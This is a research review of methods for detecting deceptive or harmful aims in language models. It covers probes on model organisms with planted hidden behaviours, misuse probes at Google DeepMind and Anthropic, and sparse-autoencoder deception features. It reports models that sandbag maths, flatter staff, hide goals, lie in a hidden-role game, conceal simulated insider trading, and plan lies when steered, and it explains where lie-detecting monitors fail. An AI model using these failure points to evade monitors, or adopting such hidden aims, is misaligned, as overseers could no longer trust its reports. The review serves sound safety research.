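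Bird-labs was the easiest of the eight organisms tested. The other seven were the newer Qwen versions from Cooney and colleagues. For each one, the researchers compared lies about its own secret with honest denials of the others' secrets. They again removed the reasoning, and they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" after each denial. The self-report column uses only the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to that question, without a probe.

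| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic staff | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
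| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

Both detection rates use a limit of 2% false positives. The median is 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so on the typical organism the probe does little better than asking the model and looking at how confidently it answers. But the two methods do well on different organisms, so an auditor might benefit from using both.

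Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism isn't a clear failure, because it may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. When they put a maths question and the model's wrong answer before the denial, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But a reader could also notice the wrong answer, so including it makes the test easier in another way.

Their explanation also creates a difficulty, because they had kept only lies for which the model's reasoning mentioned the secret. In one case, the model had written that it was "indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". In a separate comparison, the probe's AUROC was only 0.70 even with access to the reasoning. Either the probe misses some real lies, or written reasoning is poor evidence of what a model believes, which would cast doubt on the labels for all seven earlier organisms.

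### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their figures of 0.995 and 0.50 to 0.65 suggest, because the first is an AUROC for one experiment and the others are median balanced accuracies. A probe that catches 40% of lies with false positives limited to 2% has a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, close to the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their best probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe still ranks answers better than the earlier probe. On the seven shared designs, they report a median AUROC of 0.94 when their probe's input included the reasoning, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. They estimate that probe design explains somewhat less than half of this gap if they compare their main probe with their best single-layer linear probe, and all of it if they compare it with their worst. Any remainder could come from the much larger training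 set, the different questions or the choice of honest answers for comparison, and they haven't separated these effects. They also tested only the newer Qwen organisms, whereas the earlier results cover both versions.

The difference in thresholds matters more for judging an unknown model. Cooney and colleagues trained their probes on each organism but set the thresholds with everyday instructions, so they didn't need to know which denials were honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each 2% threshold on the same honest denials they used to evaluate the probe, which they could identify because they knew every organism's secret. An auditor doesn't know which of an unfamiliar model's denials are honest, so the 40% figure may be optimistic even for a model much like these.

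### Calibrating a probe on the model itself

An auditor can test a model in many ways that no examiner could test Semrau. A model doesn't get tired or remember the last test, and processing the same text again gives practically the same activations, so the poor test-retest reliability of brain scans is not an issue here. The auditor can also ask about one goal in fifty different ways, collect many answers to each question and average the scores.

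Averaging repeated tests reduces random error but not systematic error. A probe that responds to the topic of graphics chips will do so every time. The tests also have to cover different situations, for much the same reason that a relationship found across people may not hold within one person. An auditor who questioned bird-labs a thousand times as a free user would correctly find its denials honest but might wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may believe it has no such goal.

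The auditor could estimate the probe's false positive rate without knowing the model's secrets by asking the model about several hundred possible aims. Nearly all its denials would presumably be honest, and any that scored unusually high would be worth investigating. With 500 possible aims and a 2% false positive rate, the auditor would have about ten false leads. The probe would also flag the real aim about 40% of the time, if that aim was on the list and the probe performed as it did on the median organism. That would be useful for the weak hope but not the strong one.

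Copying the model also lets the auditor measure how many lies the probe misses, by training a known secret into the copy and testing the probe on it. A court can't do this with Semrau, because nobody can make a copy of him that is known to be lying. But the eight organisms are all modified copies of the same Qwen model, and the share of lies caught still ranges from 5% to 94% across them. A detection rate measured on a copy may therefore be wrong for the original if the two hide different secrets.

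The probe's catch rate greatly affects how much evidence an auditor needs for a verdict. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain hidden aim and wants enough evidence to lower that estimate to 5%. If the probe catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest denials, this takes about six denials in a row with no flag. At the catch rate for bird-labs it takes two, and at the rate for the maths organism it takes 95. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely when the auditor uses the same probe and keeps asking the same model about the same aim. The auditor also cannot know which of the three rates applies to an aim that nobody has seen before.

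### Aims that nobody planted

Neither study tested a model that had developed a hidden aim by accident. Every organism learned its secret from a model that was following written instructions, and Cooney and colleagues warn that lying that emerges in other ways may look different inside the model. This is a serious concern because, in their gender experiment, moving the secret from the instructions into training seemed to be enough to weaken their best probe. They also didn't train any organism to evade the detectors.

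Requiring confirmed examples introduces another bias. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed. They can't include an aim that leaves no trace in a model's reasoning or behaviour, even though it might be harder to detect than any of these lies.

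The closest thing to a natural case is a test of Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions. No experimenter had trained these models to give false answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probes without retraining the probes and reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The thresholds also transferred fairly well. With a threshold set on honest examples from the FIBS data, the main probe caught at least 86% of the larger Qwen models' false answers and flagged at most 4% of their true ones. On the smallest model, it also flagged most of the true answers.

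These are the most encouraging results for a model that nobody has specially prepared, but they have weaknesses. Another AI system judged which answers were false, and a false answer doesn't show that the model believed otherwise. The researchers used only the answers it rated clearly false or clearly true, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The true answers also came from at most 22 of the 90 questions, so the probe may partly have distinguished between topics rather than between true and false answers.

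Unplanned deception may also have no common internal sign for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare it to a chess program that often plays a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search for the best move. The researchers don't think language models work quite this way, but a model could likewise mislead people regularly without any one internal state occurring each time.

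## Probes for harmful intent: the user's request or the model's aim

Most probes for "harmful intent" are meant to detect the user's intent. They read a model's activations while it processes a user's message, and they flag the message if it seems to ask for help with something dangerous. The term can be misread as referring to hidden aims in the model itself, like those that researchers planted in model organisms.

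### Four meanings of a high score

A high score could reflect any of four things.

| What the score may track | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful words in the input | "How to kill a Python process", a routine question about stopping a program |
| A harmful request by the user | A request for working attack code, phrased as an ordinary programming task |
| The model's tendency to refuse | An overcautious model declines a harmless question |
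| An aim of the model's own | Bird-labs steers innocent questions about graphics chips towards one company |

Harmful words, harmful requests and refusals usually occur together in a probe's training data. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It subtracts the average activations for one set from those for the other and calls the result a refusal direction. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, computes a similar difference from the same two collections but treats it as a sign of a harmful request. Either interpretation could be right, because AdvBench prompts contain harmful words, ask for harmful things and usually make a model refuse.

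There may also be more than one such direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that two ways of summarising the activations at the same layer gave nearly perpendicular directions, both of which separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The same model reads every prompt, however, so its own aim doesn't vary between the two halves of the training data, and the probe can't learn to detect it. Even a model with no harmful aim has to recognise a request for a bomb in order to refuse it. A high score is therefore about as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, which gives it a Bayes factor close to 1 as evidence about the model's aim. A model with a harmful aim could also pursue it while answering a harmless question, and a probe for harmful requests would miss this.

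Deception probes only partly fill this gap. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that the probes' reported successes all involve models that are lying. A model that pursued a harmful aim openly might not trigger them. To train a probe for aims, researchers would need responses to the same prompts from models that have the aim and models that don't, as in the model-organism experiments.

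### Malicious-input probes outside their training data

It is also unclear whether these probes detect harmful requests or only harmful-looking text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested this on versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven collections of malicious prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and four collections of harmless ones (the instructions in Alpaca and Dolly, and the factual questions in SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions). The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

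The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one malicious collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on collections not used in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes classified correctly in four of the 14 combinations.

| Model and malicious training set | Same collections | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) | Dolly (harmless) |
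|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 89.8 |

Across all 14 combinations, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the malicious collections but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, because the probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless. The last probe in the table flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so in a mixture of the two, every flagged prompt would be harmless. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe could do well in training by flagging questions.

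Further tests examined what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, usually exceeded 95% accuracy when trained and tested on the same collections. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb", for example, into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals labelled only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts harmless and falsely flagged the rest. When GPT-4o reworded the altered prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words such as "kill". The researchers concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns of phrasing.

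The bread example is good evidence for this, though the test is demanding because the training data contained no harmless prompts in the same form as the harmful ones. The recovery after rewording is less convincing, because a probe that labels most unfamiliar text harmless would classify reworded harmless prompts correctly regardless of their meaning. Reworded harmful prompts would have been a useful comparison.

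When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves whether prompts from four collections were safe, each model was right at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. The probes did about as well on versions of the models from before safety training, so the probes' success on familiar prompts didn't depend on a learned tendency to refuse.

More varied training data seems to help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.912 for activation probes tested on collections left out of training. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections and, just before reading the activations, added an instruction to classify the message. The instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so David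 and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. Part of the improvement over Wang and colleagues' earlier results may also come from the difference in measures, since they reported accuracy, which depends on a threshold, unlike AUROC.

Schwarz tested a harder distinction with 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Analysing a malicious program after an attack, for instance, involves much of the same vocabulary as adapting it for another attack. Probes on five models had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the broad task but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. At the original thresholds, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 on one Llama model).

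Yet these probes seldom flagged XSTest prompts, which had caused many false alarms for Wang and colleagues. A low false positive rate on one set of innocent lookalikes evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The harmful request in each pair still usually got the higher score, and training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations contained the relevant information, but probes trained on the usual data didn't use it.

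### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for cases where a request's harmfulness and the model's response did not match. They compared activations in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 at two points, the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token before the model's reply.

At the first point, the activations grouped requests mainly by harmfulness, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the second point, they grouped requests by the model's response, so harmless requests that the model refused resembled the refused harmful ones. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction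 and 0 means perpendicular.

Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it. The refusal could mean that the model now judged the request harmful, or only that it had become more likely to say no. To tell which, the researchers asked after each request whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged the request harmful would answer "Certainly", while one that had only become more likely to refuse would still tend to answer "No".

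When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the model began to answer "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No". They got similar results with other wordings and models.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the internal signal and observed the effect on the model's judgement. Brain-scan studies of lying only record activity, so they can't provide the same kind of evidence. The experiment doesn't show that the harmfulness direction affects only that judgement, and the judgement is still about the user's request.

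The distinction can also help detect when a model wrongly refuses or accepts a request. A score based on the harmfulness direction correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the three models had refused. It was less consistent on harmful requests that they had accepted, correctly classifying 94% for Llama 2 but only 55% for Qwen 2.

Words, harm and refusal still influence one another. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared neutral text with versions containing harm-related words in eight models and measured how the words shifted the activations. Adding the same kind of shift to the neutral text's activations raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39, while random shifts of the same size raised it by at most 0.02. In examples from *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 strongly identified a request as harmful, but later layers determined whether the model refused. A probe that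 correctly identifies a harmful request can therefore fail to predict the model's response.

The connection between judgement and refusal also varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) transferred parts of OLMo-3's activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and very little on the broader moral distinctions the model used to judge right and wrong. A similar check on Llama 3.1 suggested that its refusals did draw on broader moral content, so a finding about one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

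### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Despite these problems, two developers have built misuse probes that work well enough to use on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input.

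Security experts labelled short attack requests and "hard negatives", such as harmless questions about how a past breach happened. The researchers also used ordinary user traffic with personal information removed. They trained the probe on traffic from one Google product and tested it on traffic from another, so it couldn't succeed just by learning one user group's habits.

To choose the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. They gave ordinary traffic the largest weight because attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on that traffic would affect a great many people. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to classify the same prompts.

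| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Hard-negative conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over a conversation | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |

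The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, where harmless code surrounded a short request. The selected probe instead scores each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini, but warn that many of their results have large error bars.

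In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads Claude's activations during both the request and the reply. In training, the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word wouldn't trigger a flag. The probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) similarly requires evidence from several parts of a text, because experts' harmless discussions of these subjects use much of the same vocabulary as harmful requests.

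To compare detectors, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran the full system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow" test that recorded its decisions without applying them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to flag 0.05% of all traffic.

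More than 99% of the probe's alarms therefore didn't lead to a flag. An alarm was a reason to look more closely, much like the weak hope for lie detectors. The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so it isn't the false positive rate, though that rate can't be much higher. It also doesn't show what share of the flags were correct. If one exchange in 100,000 really sought help with such a weapon, that share would be at most 2%. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

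### Why a narrow target helps

These probes support a stronger reverse inference than a general detector of "harmful intent", partly because people can check their labels. A security expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for an attack, and another expert can review that decision, without either needing to know what Gemini believes. Researchers have to establish a model's beliefs before they can label its denial a lie.

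A narrow target also makes it easier to list the innocent explanations for a high score. Kramár and colleagues could collect questions about old breaches, code reviews and exercises from security courses, then measure how often each type caused a false alarm. This is close to Hutzler's advice to restrict reverse inference to a known task.

Testing a probe on the model it will monitor removes one group-to-individual problem, but another remains because users differ. By the table's figures, a flag on a short request multiplies the odds of an attack by about 130 if the alternative is an ordinary coding request, but by only about 14 if the alternative is a harmless security question. A professional who tests companies' defences will send many harmless security questions. She may also have permission to carry out an attack that would otherwise be a crime, and, as Schwarz points out, a probe can't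 verify that permission from the text.

The developers can accept these limits because they need only infer a dangerous request from the probe's score, which Weiskopf calls a predictive inference. No comparable set of expert labels supports a claim about the model's own aim. Anthropic's probe covers replies as well as requests, so it might flag a model that offered weapons advice without being asked. But the probe was trained on labels for harmful content, so the flag wouldn't show whether the model intended harm or made a mistake.

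## Sparse-autoencoder features labelled "deception"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into many recurring patterns, called features. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand what it should detect. People or other models name the features afterwards. A developer can then search the names for "deception" and check whether the matching features are active while the model answers. Concluding from an active feature that the model is deceiving someone is still a reverse inference, and its strength depends on how the feature got its name.

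### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A single number in a model's activations seldom has a clear meaning. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than their activations have numbers. Each concept may be represented as a direction, a pattern across many numbers, and these directions may overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover them.

Its first part, the encoder, turns the activations x for one token into a much longer list of feature strengths. Each strength is a weighted sum of the activations, with negative totals set to zero:

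fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations by adding up one direction d for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature and so favours rebuilding each token's activations from only a few features. λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖d‖, because otherwise training could shrink it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Neither term measures whether a feature matches a human concept. Researchers hope that features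 which compress the activations well will also match human concepts, and often they seem to.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the real ones. The researchers thought the model had many more features than they had found.

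These gaps matter if a developer wants to clear a model of deception because no deception feature was active. The relevant signal could be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or in a feature that nobody has connected with deception.

### How a feature gets its name

Researchers name a feature by running a large collection of text through the model and looking at the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with examples from its top 20 passages and used language models to write short labels in bulk. They named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge.

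The researchers then checked how well such names fit. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the name has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the name describes it cleanly). The names fit strong activations very well but weak ones less well. The bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts. The researchers had picked these four features because their meanings were simple.

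Templeton and colleagues call this property specificity, but it is closer to positive predictive value, the share of activations in which the concept is present. Laken confused the same two quantities in the Semrau case. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, the share of texts about a concept in which the feature is active, because it is hard to collect such texts without bias. The bridge feature passed a basic check, since it was the most active feature, on average, in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. There is no equally obvious text for testing a deception feature.

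An invented example shows how little the strongest activations reveal about either quantity. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 of 10 million texts, and the 20 texts that activate it most strongly all describe betrayals. Someone reads those 20, which are 0.2% of the texts that activate the feature, and names it "deception". Suppose also that only 2,000 of the 10,000 texts involve deception, compared with 100,000 in the whole collection. A text that activates the feature then has a 20% chance of involving deception, and the feature misses 98% of the texts that involve it. Its activity would still multiply the odds of deception by about 25, but someone who read only the top 20 texts would choose the same name if the multiplier were 2 or 2,000.

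The label also generalises from a collection of texts, so using it to judge one response is a group-to-individual inference. A feature that picks out betrayals in novels might respond to something else in customer-service chats. The training text for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs included no conversations in the format the model uses with its users.

A better way to test a feature's label is to try inputs that distinguish it from other plausible labels. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that responded to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The feature also responded to the misspelling in two other programming languages but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to a division by zero, which contains no misspelling. The researchers concluded that the feature represents many kinds of error in code, and that other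 features probably cover further kinds.

### Reading about a lie and telling one

Deception is harder to test this way because a text can describe deception or be deceptive itself. An accurate newspaper report about a fraud trial describes deception, while a fraudster's letter contains a lie but may never mention lying. A model can process either text without deceiving anyone, and it can also deceive a user in a conversation about an unrelated topic.

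| | The model is deceiving the user | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about deception | It bluffs in a game of hidden roles | It summarises a fraud trial |
| The text is about something else | It falsely claims to have cleared out an inbox | It gives a recipe |

A feature labelled "deception" because of the texts that activate it most strongly probably tracks whether a text is about deception, but a developer who wants to catch a lying model needs a feature that tracks whether the model itself is lying.

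The deception-related features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet have this problem. They include features for treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, manipulation and secrecy. The passages that most strongly activate the treacherous-turn feature include a complaint about companies that change their behaviour once a takeover is complete. Those for the biding-time feature include one about a character who keeps quiet for nearly ten years while planning revenge. People wrote these passages, mostly about other people, and the model was only processing them.

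The researchers warned against reading too much into such features, because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Human writing contains many stories of betrayal, so it would be surprising if a model trained on a wide range of it had no features for them. The researchers wrote that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a more interesting question is when they activate.

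They also looked at which features were active when someone asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How are you doing?" and "What's going on in your head?", leaving out any that a question about the weather also activated. The rest included features for ghosts, being trapped, an AI that escapes human control, and people who insincerely reply that they are fine. These features can be active without the model confessing to anything. The researchers point out that a model may use a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. The feature for insincere replies may be active simply because people in ordinary writing often answer "How are you doing?" insincerely.

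### Labelled features during a strategic lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labelled features while models were lying. The test adapts a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model plays the hidden Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. It receives a transcript of five invented rounds, and in the sixth the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose it the game. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

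All 38 models in the main version lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the rates for individual models are very uncertain. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with 2 lies in 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The prompt also instructs the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether models lie spontaneously. It is also debatable whether a lie inside a game counts as deceiving the user.

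The researchers then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, for features with names related to deception. They checked whether these features were active in examples of lying from the game. Features named "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of these examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The same four features were also mostly inactive in selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

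It is surprising that these features did not activate, because the prompt calls the game one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", and a candidate who denies belonging to his own party is a fair example of falsehood in political speech. The difference between reading about lies and telling them can't easily explain this. The features' names may be too broad. For example, a feature called "falsehoods in political speech" might respond only to journalists' accounts of politicians' false claims, and its top 20 passages would look the same whether it responded only to those accounts or to political falsehoods in general.

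The result for secrecy also needs a comparison to be useful. The game is built around hidden roles, so the feature might be just as active when the model plays an honest Liberal. An appendix describes the features for secrecy, "deception and betrayal" and political lies as "consistently flagged". This may mean only that they came up consistently in the keyword search, but it makes the finding harder to interpret. The study is good evidence that a developer can't assume a labelled feature will be active when a model lies. It doesn't report how often each feature was active in lies and in matched honest answers, so it can't show how bad these features are as detectors.

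### SAE features and ordinary probes

A developer could ignore the features' labels and use the features to build a detector. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried something like this with 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. They sorted the replies by whether the model carried out the trade, found a trade but didn't execute it, or did neither. They then looked for the features whose average activity differed most between replies where the model traded and replies where it refused. Charts of these features showed the two groups fairly well separated, and the researchers suggest that such patterns could support risk assessment.

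The most distinctive features include ones labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which suggests a more mundane explanation. Unlike a refusal, a reply that places an order has to state how many shares to buy, so these features may only register what the reply contains. Carrying out an illegal trade is also not in itself a lie. With 65,000 features to choose from, about 3,250 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance even if none were related to the outcome. The researchers would need to settle on a set of features and then test it on new prompts, much as Poldrack did with the rearrest data.

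Templeton and colleagues compared features with probes more directly. For a few concepts, they built a simple probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature, subtracting the average activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them most strongly. When they added the probe directions to the model's activations, most didn't change its behaviour in the expected way, even where the corresponding feature did.

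The researchers limit their conclusion in favour of SAEs to cases where examples are scarce. Their comparison concerns how easily people can interpret a direction and steer with it, rather than how well the direction detects lies. Someone with thousands of labelled lies can train a probe on all of the activations, including the part that an SAE fails to rebuild, and can measure how often the probe is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also reports that SAE features "often fail to generalize", citing other researchers' work on using them in probes.

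An SAE's main advantage is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Training it once produces millions of features, and a researcher can often find a relevant one with one or a few prompts. Templeton and colleagues had no reason to build a probe for "internal conflict", but they came across such a feature while studying an untruthful answer.

However, the set of features isn't unique. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained SAEs can find different individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy are reproducible. A subspace is the set of all patterns that a group of directions can produce in combination. Different groups of directions can produce the same subspace, just as different pairs of arrows drawn on a sheet of paper can be combined to reach any point on the sheet.

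For instance, one SAE might have separate features for lies about money and lies about love, while a second SAE, trained on the same model, might have separate features for lies told out of greed and lies told out of shame. Both could reconstruct the activations equally well. A developer who flagged answers whenever a particular feature was active would flag different ones depending on which SAE the training happened to produce. In the brain-scan studies, a man's score could change because his brain activity varied between sessions, but here the model and its activations are identical, and the variation comes entirely from the SAE.

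Templeton and colleagues recognised a related risk, that some of their results might change if an SAE grouped fine-grained concepts of dishonesty differently. Training several SAEs and relying only on what they have in common would reduce this risk. But what they have in common might be a group of features, and someone would still have to label the group.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

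In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some voxels appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a very large number of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed the significance threshold by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on AI models needs a similar check. The researcher takes a network with the same design but random weights, which has learned nothing, and applies the same method to it. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, then an equally convincing explanation of the real model is weak evidence. The check can be a formal test with B random networks:

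p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments apply this test to linear probes. In one, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second experiment, which identified parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

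Random networks can do this because the input already contains much of the information. The word "dreadful" produces roughly the same pattern every time it passes through a network with fixed random weights, so a probe can learn to recognise it. A probe for deception could recognise words such as "liar" or "pretend" even in an untrained network. If its accuracy were compared only with chance, the result would look like evidence of what the model had computed, even though the words alone explain it.

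The same problem affects SAEs, which can find apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) concerns the kind of score that researchers use to check feature labels on a large scale. Typically, one model describes a feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature will be active. If random networks get similar scores, a high score for a "deception" feature doesn't show that the trained model has a concept of deception.

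It doesn't show that the trained model lacks the concept either. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. It is hard to see how a network with random weights could connect a photograph with a Korean sentence. A feature that responded to lies in any language and on any subject, but not to honest text containing the same words, would be similarly hard to dismiss as something a random network could produce.

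*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating a random network as only a minimum requirement. Comparing against one rules out explanations based on the input alone. Comparing against a partly trained copy of the model can show when the signal appeared during training, and shuffling the labels can show whether the method finds patterns in noise. None of these tests would distinguish a feature for lying from one for role-play, since a trained model could have learned both.

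### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature, which correlations can't show, by changing the feature and watching what the model does. This technique is called steering. Templeton and colleagues kept the prompt the same and fixed features at multiples of the highest strength they had observed. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

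Some of their examples concern dishonesty more directly.

| Feature | Setting | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 times maximum | In its written reasoning, it plans to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10 times maximum | It writes a scam email after refusing to do so by default |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times maximum | It calls the user a genius for "inventing" an old saying |
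| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 times maximum | It admits that it can't really forget a word |

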